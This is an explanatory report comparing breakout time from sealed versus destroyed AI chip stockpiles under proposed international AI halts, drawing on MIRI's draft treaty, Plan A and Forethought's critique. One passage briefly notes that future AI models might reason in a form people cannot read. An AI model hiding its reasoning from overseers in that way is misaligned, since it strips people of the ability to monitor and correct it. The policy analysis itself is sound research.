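# Breakout time from sealed AI chip stockpiles compared with destroyed ones

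## What breakout time means for stored and destroyed AI chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard for comparing them. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, and only a few companies can make them, so proposals for an international halt to advanced AI development tend to start with controlling the chips. If an agreement took some chips out of use, its parties would have to decide whether to destroy them or keep them under seal.

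Sealed chips keep some of their value, and their owners can switch them back on, either after the agreement ends or in violation of it. Breakout is a state's open or secret departure from an agreement in order to do the AI development it forbids. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out to some stated result, such as a working cluster of chips.

A sealed stockpile should give a shorter breakout time than a destroyed one, but there seems to be no published estimate of how much shorter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It acknowledges a concern that the mere existence of AI chips makes breakout too quick, whereas a country might need a decade or more if both the chips and their supply chain were gone. The decade figure assumes the loss of both, and a state that has destroyed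 its chips but can still buy or make new ones is in a very different position.

### Chips, servers and clusters

A state can own many AI chips and still be some way from having a training cluster, which is a large group of chips joined by a fast network so that they can train one model together. A single chip can't train a significant model on its own. In a cluster, each chip works on part of the job and swaps results with the others at every step, so chips on a slow network spend much of their time waiting. An H100 chip normally sits with seven others in a server, a metal case that also holds ordinary processors, memory, storage and the links between the chips. Servers slot into racks, which are cabinets with power, cooling and network cabling. In some newer designs, a whole rack of 72 chips works as a single server. The data centre houses the racks and has its own power supply and cooling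 plant.

Most proposals would leave many chips running. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for a halt to advanced AI development, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, whose total measures the size of the run). They would also confine every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to monitored facilities, where the chips could keep running existing models. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would similarly move nearly all chips to licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

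It is hard for inspectors to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same hardware, and current chips have few security features to help them. As a fallback, the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It allow inspectors to confirm that chips are powered off if the chips are not safe to use. The notes add that gathering chips at declared sites would make them easier to destroy later if a party persists in violating the treaty.

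### The one-year goal of the Iran agreement

The idea of breakout time comes from nuclear arms control, especially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and to limit its number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Under those limits, which were to last at least ten years, Iran would have needed at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association (2021) reports that Iran would have needed two to three months before the negotiations.

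The agreement is effectively no longer in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week". State Department officials thought that returning to the old limits would not have restored the full year, because Iran had by then learned to run better centrifuges. Limits on AI chips, like limits on centrifuges, will not remove know-how.

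The one-year figure covered only the time Iran would have needed to produce the nuclear material for a weapon. In *Appendix D*, a note on breakout calculations, the Arms Control Association stresses that Iran would then have needed several months or longer to make the metal core, assemble the weapon and fit it to a missile. The estimate also covered only the facilities Iran had declared, although US officials thought Iran was more likely to use a covert site. Breakout time measures a government's technical capacity, not whether it wants to use that capacity, a caution the group repeats in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*.

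Negotiators used the figure anyway, because they could calculate it from things inspectors could count. Chips suit this treatment fairly well. In one respect they resemble centrifuges more than uranium, since they do the work and are still there afterwards. (Iran kept a reserve of centrifuges in storage under the agreement.)

### Where to stop the clock

Breakout time for AI could end at any of three points. The first is when a training cluster of a stated size is working. The second is when that cluster has completed a stated amount of computing, measured in FLOP. The third is when a model has a dangerous capability, meaning it can do whatever the agreement exists to prevent.

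A proposal published in September 2026 applies the logic of the Iran agreement to AI. It measures breakout time up to the point when an AI can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons, and calls for that time to be at least two to three years. This length leaves a margin for error, because better models speed up the making of their successors, so any forecast of how long is left could be badly wrong. If a target of three years turned out to be one, slow-moving governments would still have time to react, whereas a target of one year might turn out to be four months.

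The proposal's author thought full self-improvement was only one or two years away at the current pace, so a two-to-three-year margin would mean rolling back AI capabilities. The author's instinct was to destroy the weights (the trained parameters) of some of the strongest existing models. A pause could permit a stronger model and keep the same breakout time if it allowed fewer chips. However, the proposal does not cover chip controls, including whether surplus chips should be destroyed or stored.

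It makes sense to measure breakout time up to a dangerous capability, because that is the result people fear, but nobody can say how long the final stage takes. The AI policy researcher Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks the decisive change could conceivably take seconds, or that the most dangerous activities might take months or more: "We just don't know yet." *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists breakout times as an open research question and warns that they may be very short, even with little computing power, if a state already has AI that can automate AI research.

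*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), models two countries that pause AI development, one of them six months behind, while computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years in, it would need 5.7 months. If it had as much computing power as the leader from the outset, the initial 12 months would fall to 4.4. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and several of its inputs are another group's judgments, so these figures are not forecasts. But it is plausible that more computing power would shorten breakout time, which is a reason to limit the stock of usable chips during a pause.

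The first two end points are more useful for comparing stored with destroyed chips, because storage and destruction differ in how soon a state has a cluster. If the state then needs the same additional time to reach a dangerous capability on both paths, the difference between the paths can be estimated without knowing whether that time is nine months or two. The additional time may not be quite the same, however. A state waiting for new chips could improve its algorithms in the meantime, and the new chips might be better than the old ones. Both effects would make the gap in time to a dangerous capability smaller than the gap in time to a cluster.

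When no end point is stated, breakout time means the time needed to get a training cluster working. Warning time is the part of breakout time that remains after other states detect the violation.

### Three storage conditions, and destruction

"Stored" can describe very different situations. What matters is how much of the cluster stays attached to the chips.

| Condition | What it means | What a violator must do |
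|---|---|---|
| Sealed in place | Chips stay in their racks with network and cooling attached, powered off and under inspectors' seals | Break the seals, restore power, test and repair |
| Stored as servers | Complete servers sit in a monitored warehouse, apart from their data hall and network | Also move the servers, install them and connect power, cooling and network |
| Stored as parts | Chips or boards sit apart from their servers and from everything else needed to run them | Also find or build matching servers and reassemble them |
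| Destroyed | Nobody can return the chips to working order | Obtain other chips |

Sealing chips in place has the closest precedent in the verification literature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers unplugging a whole data centre, which outsiders could check using its power draw, knowledge of its backup generators and perhaps thermal imaging. Operators could also unplug only certain chips or servers, with cameras or visiting inspectors to confirm it. Both options are meant as an emergency shutdown. Sealing would keep the chips off for years and would also require proof that nobody had removed or swapped the hardware.

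Destruction means irreparable physical damage to the chip. Removing a chip from its server, wiping its software or locking it with a code does not count, because a determined state might undo any of these. An agreement would also have to specify what else must be destroyed. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling as well as chips. A state that had to destroy only its chips would keep its otherwise functional data centres and the people who know how to run them.

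Neither storing nor destroying declared chips affects the undeclared ones, which a state holds but has not reported. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners behind Plan A estimate that they could track down 98.5% of existing chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, a January 2026 release from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's cumulative stock above 15 million H100-equivalents, so the remaining 1.5% could still be more than 225,000 H100-equivalents.

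### The reference stockpile

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, used as a unit to add up the capacity of different chips. Scher and colleagues compare chips at 16-bit precision, where an H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares them at 8-bit. The choice doesn't change the count for H100s and usually changes it little for other chips.

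The worked example is a state that has taken one million H100-equivalents out of use. The assumed size of this reference stockpile is roughly the computing capacity of one very large site today. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives this as 7% of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million.

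Power is the other measure of size. At 700 watts each, a million H100s draw 0.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, which gives 1.4 gigawatts. Its more detailed method multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, then by a factor for cooling and losses. With Epoch AI's peak value of 1.4 for that factor, peak draw is about 1.8 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a stockpile of them with the same computing capacity would need less power.

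The computing rate follows from two more assumptions. Each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, a rounding of the 16-bit figure, and a real training run achieves 40% of the peak:

10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the stockpile can perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in a month. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1/250 of that amount.

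The 40% figure is somewhat cautious. The notes on If Anyone Builds It use 50%, described there as realistic but optimistic, and 8-bit arithmetic, which makes an H100 about twice as fast. Under those assumptions, the same chips would do two and a half times as much computation.

The time to a stated amount of computing is the time to a working cluster plus that amount divided by the cluster's rate. With the full stockpile, 10²⁷ FLOP would take 29 days of computing, or 58 days if only half the chips worked. The 10²⁴ FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training would take the full stockpile 42 minutes. Even 10,000 of the million chips, working as one cluster, would reach that threshold in about three days.

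## The case for destroying surplus chips

One proposed US–China agreement would have each country destroy a fraction of its AI chips once AI reaches a certain level of capability. The proposal was a response to the common complaint that a deal to slow AI development would be too hard to verify. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed far more easily than they can judge what a running chip is doing.

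The author concedes that a broader agreement would probably be better if governments carried it out well, because monitored chips could still be used for safety research or ordinary commercial work. Destroying the chips is a cruder option for governments that don't trust the monitoring.

This argument compares destroyed chips with chips in use, and it is weaker when applied to sealed ones. Outsiders can confirm that sealed chips are off, so for the first few months sealing might be about as easy to verify as destruction. The advantage of destruction grows over the years, because inspectors certify a destroyed chip once but have to keep checking a sealed one for as long as the agreement lasts, which could be decades. Until inspectors certify that a chip has been destroyed, an agreement can count it as working.

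The proposal refers readers to "Cull the GPUs", a post by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) Culling does not seem to be Kokotajlo's first choice now. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the least bad plan he knows of is Plan A, which would keep the chips and build many more.

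### How destruction affects breakout

A state can't restart chips it has destroyed, and nobody else can seize them. If the chips are sealed, everyone's safety depends on the guards, whoever controls the territory, and each later government of the country that owns them. A new leader who disliked the agreement would inherit a million working chips.

Sealed chips are also useful as a threat. A government that could restart a large stockpile at short notice might hint at doing so whenever it wanted a concession. Rivals that feared a restart would have a reason to act first.

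*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes a closely related argument about chips in use. Plan A would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while computing capacity kept growing, roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder because it would do no harm while the deal held, but if the deal collapsed it would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves.

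The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A collapse in 2033, after a 100-fold increase, would therefore lead to an explosion about 25 times as fast. By 2040 the increase would be 10,000-fold, and the explosion would be about 600 times as fast.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of how much time destroying chips would add, provided it also holds when the stock shrinks. If a state would need 12 months to go through an intelligence explosion with its full stock, it would need five times as long, or five years, with 10% of the stock, unless it obtained more chips. Sealing the other 90% instead of destroying it would add only the restart time to the original 12 months. This difference explains why people who worry about fast breakouts want the surplus chips destroyed. The fivefold figure is a judgment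 rather than a measurement, and the 12 months is an assumption for this example.

Destroying chips early also avoids having to do it in a crisis. Under Plan A, each side threatens to destroy the other's data centres if the other breaks the deal. To make this threat credible, nearly all US data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's would be in Canada. Forethought doubts that either side would follow through. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. The violator might win if the other side hesitated for a few days.

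A government that destroys its surplus chips at the start gives them up when support for the agreement is presumably strongest. Nobody later has to order an attack on another country's property at a few days' notice.

Plan A also includes a reserve of chips that this threat would not cover. Countries would keep some chips in what Forethought calls cold storage, in proportion to their holdings before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. By 2040, China would have more than half as much running capacity as the United States. If each side then destroyed the other's data centres, only the stored chips would remain, and China would be back to a tenth of the American total. A stored reserve could therefore affect which countries are willing to break an agreement, even if the chips never left storage.

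Forethought does not recommend destroying existing chips. It would start by banning new computing capacity and chip factories, and let software improve slowly. One reason is that a government can add chips later, though this takes a while, whereas people will be very reluctant to destroy chips that have become valuable. That is a good reason to act before the stock grows, but it also suggests that destroying the present stock, which is already very valuable, would meet a lot of resistance.

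### Removing the factories as well

The value of destroying surplus chips depends largely on how quickly the state could make new ones. Forethought makes the same point about Plan A's threat, which would have to extend to chip factories.

An essay from April 2026 proposes getting rid of the chips and the plants that make them. The essay argues that this is feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and China's SMIC is further back. Governments could buy out the companies and pay well above the market price for any unrecorded chips that people handed in. They might also have to monitor former industry workers in case they started again elsewhere.

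The essay's main argument is that if the chips remain, governments that fear AI may end up monitoring everyone's computing or bombing data centres in a panic. Watching a small number of former chip engineers would be far less intrusive. The author adds that the plan gets less effective with time, because chip-making know-how spreads and AI models that anyone can download become more powerful.

It is less clear how much ordinary chip-making would survive. The essay proposes reversing about a decade of progress in AI hardware. Its author expects consumers to lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much recently. One reader asked whether TSMC would have to close, which would affect far more than AI.

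In a discussion of Plan A, another reader suggested also destroying the lithography machines and the equipment used to build them, and splitting up the engineering teams so that their shared knowledge would be lost. Limits on Iran's centrifuges left its engineers' knowledge intact. Chip-making knowledge might be easier to lose because much of it is spread across teams, and no single engineer has all of it.

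One of Plan A's planners replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little under Plan A, because the lawful projects would be much larger. If nearly all the lawful chips were gone, the same project could be a serious contender. The planner imagined it still running in 2040, after making its algorithms ten or a hundred times better, while negotiations over how to restart AI development dragged on.

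A hidden project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have less than 1% of a world stock of 15 million. If governments destroyed 99% of that stock, the project would have two-thirds as much computing power as all the lawful owners combined.

### The loss of civilian value

Supporters of destruction often cite START and New START, the treaties under which the United States and Russia reduced their nuclear arsenals. A commenter on the original proposal called this a bad analogy because even very old GPUs can do useful civilian work, while warheads beyond what deterrence requires have no economic use apart from any uranium that can be diluted into reactor fuel.

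Destroying surplus chips is costly. An H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, and *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price at $40,000. At those prices, a reference stockpile of only H100s would have cost $30 billion to $40 billion, excluding servers and buildings, though used chips would be worth less.

Destroying a chip instead of sealing it gives up only the work the chip could have done after the agreement ended, because a sealed chip does no civilian work either. This loss shrinks as the chip ages. It could be most of the chip's value if the agreement lasts two years, but there may be little left to lose after twenty.

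The burden would also fall unevenly, because the two countries start with very different stocks. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If both countries destroyed 90% of their chips, the United States would still have ten times as many as China, based on the shares that Forethought gives. To reach parity, the United States would have to destroy 90% of its stock and China none. The original proposal does not require equal fractions, so negotiators could agree on cuts between these two options, but any unequal cut would be harder for Washington to accept.

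### Deep cuts need an accurate count

A commenter on the proposal pointed out that counting errors matter more when a deal removes a larger share of the chips. Suppose a deal is meant to destroy 90% of a country's chips, but the count misses 5% of the total. The country keeps the 10% it was allowed plus the uncounted 5%, or about 15% in total, which is 50% more than intended.

The exact figure is slightly lower, because the 90% applies only to the chips that were counted. If *d* is the fraction destroyed and *m* is the fraction missed, the share that survives is

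1 − *d*(1 − *m*)

With *d* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.05, this gives 14.5%. For a country with 10 million H100-equivalents, inspectors would count 9.5 million and see 8.55 million destroyed. That leaves 950,000 declared chips and 500,000 hidden ones, or 1.45 million in total, compared with 1 million if none were hidden. The hidden chips are more dangerous because inspectors can monitor the rest.

| Share of counted chips destroyed | Intended remainder | Remainder if 1.5% missed | Remainder if 5% missed | Remainder if one-third missed |
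|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.8% | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.5% | 6% | 34% |

The 1.5% column uses the Plan A planners' estimate of how many chips they would fail to find. A 5% error hardly matters if the deal halves the stock, but it leaves six times the intended amount after a 99% cut. After a 90% cut, the same error would leave a state with 14.5% of its chips. Under the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, the state would then take just under four years to complete the 12-month intelligence explosion, instead of five with a correct count, so the cut would still achieve most of its purpose.

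The proposal's author expects errors of about this size, and thinks each side's intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other's stock to within 5%, because nobody will try hard to hide chips until fairly late and ordinary business records will exist. Governments could also try to prove their numbers to each other during the negotiations.

Public estimates inspire less confidence. The commenter noted that Bloomberg's estimate of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 differed by 50% from that of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, citing *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. If the higher figure is right, anyone relying on the lower one would miss a third of the chips, as in the last column of the table. The commenter also doubted that intelligence agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next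 few years, and thought China might reasonably distrust records produced by American chip companies.

Other estimates are even further apart. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) projected that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend AI chips that year, including 653,000 of the more advanced 910C. Kessler, a US official, told Congress that Huawei's capacity was at most 200,000 (Wccftech, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 as double the highest public estimate.

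IFP reports that Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100, is about 32% more powerful than a 910C, so a 910C is worth about 0.76 H100-equivalents. If we count only the 910Cs in the higher estimate and assume that all 200,000 chips in the lower one are 910Cs, the estimates still differ by about 340,000 H100-equivalents. That difference, for one company in one year, is a third of the reference stockpile.

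Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) from TSMC and was still using them up. China had also acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Someone estimating what Chinese factories can make could leave out chips assembled from foreign dies. A destruction agreement would have to cover stored dies and memory too, because an inspector counting finished chips would miss them, and a violator could assemble them into chips after the official stock had been destroyed.

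The Huawei dispute matters less for the world total. CFR calculated that even 800,000 Huawei chips would have had only about 5% of the combined computing power of Nvidia's 2025 output. But each government would be deciding how far to disarm against one particular rival, and a fourfold disagreement would probably rule out a 99% cut, at least until both sides had opened their production and sales records.

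A miscount leaves the same number of hidden chips whether the declared ones are sealed or destroyed, but sealing gives the honest side another way to respond. If it discovers that its rival kept an extra 500,000 chips, it can restart its sealed stockpile to match them. After destruction, it would have to rely on the chips it still had running and on new production.

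## The case for keeping chips in sealed or monitored storage

A government that keeps its chips can respond if a rival cheats, and it avoids throwing away expensive hardware that could do permitted work now or return to ordinary use later. Two detailed proposals, the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Plan A, would keep chips for reasons like these. Neither involves sealing a million surplus chips for decades, but together they cover most of the reasons for doing so.

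### MIRI's rules for declared chips

In the draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the limit of 16 H100s applies to chips that share a site or a fast connection, so three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed it. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all clusters on its territory that exceed the limit, move them to declared facilities and register them with the agreement's technical body. The register would list the type, number and location of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. Countries would have to update it at least every 90 days.

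Many of the chips would stay where they are. Inspectors would visit the large data centres, which could remain in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the large data centres within days or weeks. Gathering the remaining chips could take longer, because the receiving sites might need to build more capacity.

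The limit of 16 is a compromise. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP, so an undeclared cluster of that size would be poorly suited to a forbidden training run. A lower limit would leave less room for cheating, but small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to locate.

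At a declared site, owners could use their chips for permitted work under monitoring. Chips would count as sealed in place once inspectors had confirmed they were off and added seals. A country would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

Under the draft, broken, surplus or retired chips also count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Owners can't destroy chips without oversight or sell the parts without permission. Without these rules, a state with a million chips could falsely report that 5% had failed and keep 50,000 working chips in secret.

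### Why MIRI would gather chips instead of destroying them

Scher and colleagues think the only feasible alternative at present to destroying every stockpile is to gather the chips where inspectors can check them in person. Inspectors can't check remotely what today's chips are doing, and an owner whose chips were in an unknown location could decline to install monitoring software.

Better chip security would add a third option, because inspectors might then be able to monitor chips without gathering them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could resist tampering by a capable state, at least one that feared getting caught. They think governments could add such features to existing chips in one to two years if they already knew where the chips were. A government that had destroyed its chips in the meantime would have lost valuable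 hardware to solve a temporary problem.

Gathering the chips would also help deter violations. Other countries can watch and disable a few known sites more easily than thousands of scattered ones. A government that expects to lose its chips as soon as it breaks the agreement has less reason to break it.

But gathering chips in one place could also help a violator. A thousand separate clusters of 100 chips are not much use for a large training run, but in the same data centre they could be connected into a cluster of 100,000. If the state then expelled the inspectors, its breakout time might be shorter than before the agreement. Inspectors could reduce this risk by keeping the relocated servers off a common network.

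Chips in permitted use are a bigger problem because a cluster that is already running has no restart time. Under the draft's suggested standard, inspection teams should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an international airport. In that time, the reference stockpile could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 17 times the limit on training. Monitoring equipment or inspectors already on site should detect a violation much sooner than a visiting team would. Still, switching the chips off gives everyone extra time equal to the restart time.

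Scher and colleagues would counter the risk of a quick breakout with strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a violator's AI project. They say keeping the chips is an attempt to balance effectiveness against political viability, and that they may not have found the best balance. Their case for keeping chips is therefore largely a judgment about what governments would sign. Keeping the chips would let people go on using existing AI models, which large-scale destruction would make much harder.

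Stored chips become more dangerous as AI algorithms improve, so the draft would also ban research into better ones. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued through a five-year halt, a state could then do with one million H100s what would take about 240 million today.

The draft would also let factories keep making AI chips wherever inspectors could track the output. The declared stock could therefore grow during the halt, giving a violator more chips to seize each year. A government mainly worried about breakout would want to stop production as well, or at least seal the new chips.

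### Plan A's cold storage

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at everything) until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but doesn't expect governments to follow it.

Unlike MIRI, the planners want the world to have much more computing power during the slowdown. One reason is that safer methods may be less efficient. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gave the example of AI models that reason in readable text. Future designs might work faster by reasoning in a form people can't read. Developers with plenty of chips could keep using the readable version even if it needed ten times as much computing power. Chips are also easier to guard than algorithms, which a covert project could steal and copy.

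The plan relies on mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side threatens to destroy the other's new data centres, to keep the extra hardware out of a race if the deal collapses. Chips could also need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. The sites in Mongolia and Canada are a cruder backup. Neither the United States nor China could easily defend a site so close to its rival, but the staff there could destroy the chips before the rival's troops took over. Kokotajlo prefers this to data centres at home because missile strikes on Northern Virginia could start a world war. Another planner worries that if the sites were far from both countries, the two sides might fight over them or decide that an attack wasn't worthwhile.

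The cold storage reserve would be outside this arrangement. Its shares, as Forethought gives them, differ sharply from those of the running chips:

| | Share of computing power in 2040, excluding cold storage | Share of cold storage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 45% | 12% |

The reserve is meant to restore something like the old balance of power if the deal collapses. The United States could then let China catch up in running capacity without risking a permanent loss of its lead, which might make the deal easier for Washington to sign. One of the planners suggests keeping the reserve small enough to be less frightening than the running fleet. The two sides could agree to add to it, for example with models built by safe but inefficient methods and chips that can run only those models.

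Suppose a world reserve held 1.25 million H100-equivalents, including one million from the United States (the same size as the reference stockpile) and 100,000 from China. Once the chips were running, the United States could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, while China would need 290. Storing chips in these proportions would preserve the United States' tenfold lead over China.

The total size of the reserve matters as much as the shares. Plan A would pause software progress just before an intelligence explosion, so a reserve as large as the world's chip stock when the pause began would be enough to start one. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would be back where they were when they signed it, apart from the time needed to restart the chips and anything they had learned since. Inspectors would also have to guard the reserve as closely as any other sealed stockpile, since its owner could use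 it to break the deal.

Keeping the chips might save less money than it appears to. In a discussion of Plan A, one participant guessed that announcing it would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as large as dismantling the entire chip supply chain would. The plan begins with a temporary shutdown, and investors might doubt that governments would ever fully lift it. They might also dislike having data centres within reach of Chinese bombs.

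### Forethought's criticism of Plan A

Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. This stock would speed up a later race, and it would also leave more companies and countries with enough chips to start an intelligence explosion of their own. Each would have to worry that another might start first in secret.

Unused algorithms would add to the problem. Under Plan A, companies would publish their new algorithms, and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. A violator could adopt all the banned ones at once.

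A reader of the crossposted version of Forethought's essay doubted the largest speed-ups because some research takes time however many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more computing power won't produce it on the first day. This is a good objection to the idea of compressing a year of progress into a day, but it is much weaker against a smaller speed-up, which could still leave other countries too little time to respond.

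Planners propose mutually assured compute destruction to address the risk that stockpiled chips would allow a fast breakout, but Forethought sees several ways it could fail. Other countries might take days to notice a violation, by which time the violator could have copied its best models elsewhere. Destroying the data centres might take days more if the violator had secretly disabled the shutdown codes or flown in troops to defend the sites. With three or more powers, some countries would have to rely on a rival to destroy a violator's chips.

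Forethought's biggest doubt is whether a government would carry out its threat to punish a violation, since the fear of retaliation that stops countries from launching nuclear attacks would here stop them from punishing violators. The damage would also go well beyond data centres, because both sides would have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

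Cold storage makes the choice harder for China, because falling back to a tenth of the American chip total would leave it much worse placed in any race that followed. Washington would know this, so the reserve that makes the deal attractive to the United States could also make the United States harder to deter.

Forethought's growth figures imply that the loss would fall more heavily on China. Suppose the reserve were as large as the world's total stock before the deal, and running capacity had since grown 10,000-fold. Destroying the running fleets would reduce American computing power by a factor of about 4,400 and Chinese computing power by a factor of 25,000. A government that feared losing control of AI might accept this loss because both countries would be racing much more slowly than before, but one that mainly feared the other country probably would not.

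This criticism applies less to a sealed stockpile than to Plan A's running data centres. Sealed chips don't multiply, and the economy doesn't depend on them. If one country destroyed a violator's sealed chips and lost its own in return, neither would suffer much immediate economic damage. The threat to destroy a violator's stockpile would therefore be easier to believe, provided the retaliation didn't extend to data centres in use.

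A violation might also be easier to recognise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response to the scenario, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would disagree about whether a piece of AI research was dangerous. Sealed chips leave much less to argue about, because people can know that the seals are broken and the chips are on without having to decide whether an algorithm is safe.

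The same critic objects that Plan A has no agreed way of settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. American regulators think the work is dangerous, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critic doubts that governments would put so much of their economies at a rival's mercy on those terms. Either side might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, China might come to rely less on AI chips than the United States does and decide that it would gain from destroying everyone's.

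### The reply from Plan A's authors

Kokotajlo agreed in the 80,000 Hours interview that destroying the data centres would do huge economic damage, and said this was intentional, because governments would threaten destruction over tariffs if it did little harm. With so much damage at stake, a government would destroy data centres only to prevent something worse, such as a rival gaining a superintelligence that could disempower everyone else. Governments would have to settle smaller disputes by ordinary diplomacy.

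He also thinks they would notice violations quickly. Companies would publish logs of their research data centres' activity in real time, so that rival companies and foreign governments could raise the alarm. Monthly audits would give a violator weeks to work before the next check.

Kokotajlo conceded that governments might not follow through. In his scenario, a new American president favours AI, and companies think they have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other countries aren't convinced but think it will probably be fine, so they might be "too chicken" to destroy the data centres, and the United States would go ahead. He still considered this a big improvement on having no deal, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks.

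This is a reasonable argument for choosing Plan A over doing nothing. It is less useful for deciding whether to keep chips or destroy them, because destruction would also buy time and would not depend on anyone being willing to carry out a threat later. In Kokotajlo's example, the other governments hold back because they think the danger is small, but Forethought also worries about governments that recognise a serious danger and take too long to decide what to do.

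The two sides are closer on whether to build more chips. Kokotajlo called Forethought's alternative, which would ban new data centres and let algorithms improve, "a very reasonable alternative plan". He prefers to limit algorithms because governments can destroy chips but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who had worked on the scenario thought heavy limits on the supply of computing might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the scenario's authors ranked that version among about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

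Kokotajlo also explained why a ban on new data centres would slow a later race. If the deal failed, the racers would first have to build data centres, which takes a long time. Under Plan A, the chips would already exist, and the racers would only have to ignore the rules on using them. The same reasoning favours destroying chips over sealing them, as long as replacements take longer to make than sealed chips take to restart.

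The main argument for keeping the chips is that governments can change their minds about them later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that convinced world leaders to shut down AI development altogether. Governments that had already located and gathered the chips could then destroy them fairly quickly. If they had destroyed the chips early, they could reverse that decision only by making new ones. However, the option to destroy the chips later is less useful if Forethought is right that people would resist giving up such valuable hardware.

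### Facts that would settle much of the disagreement

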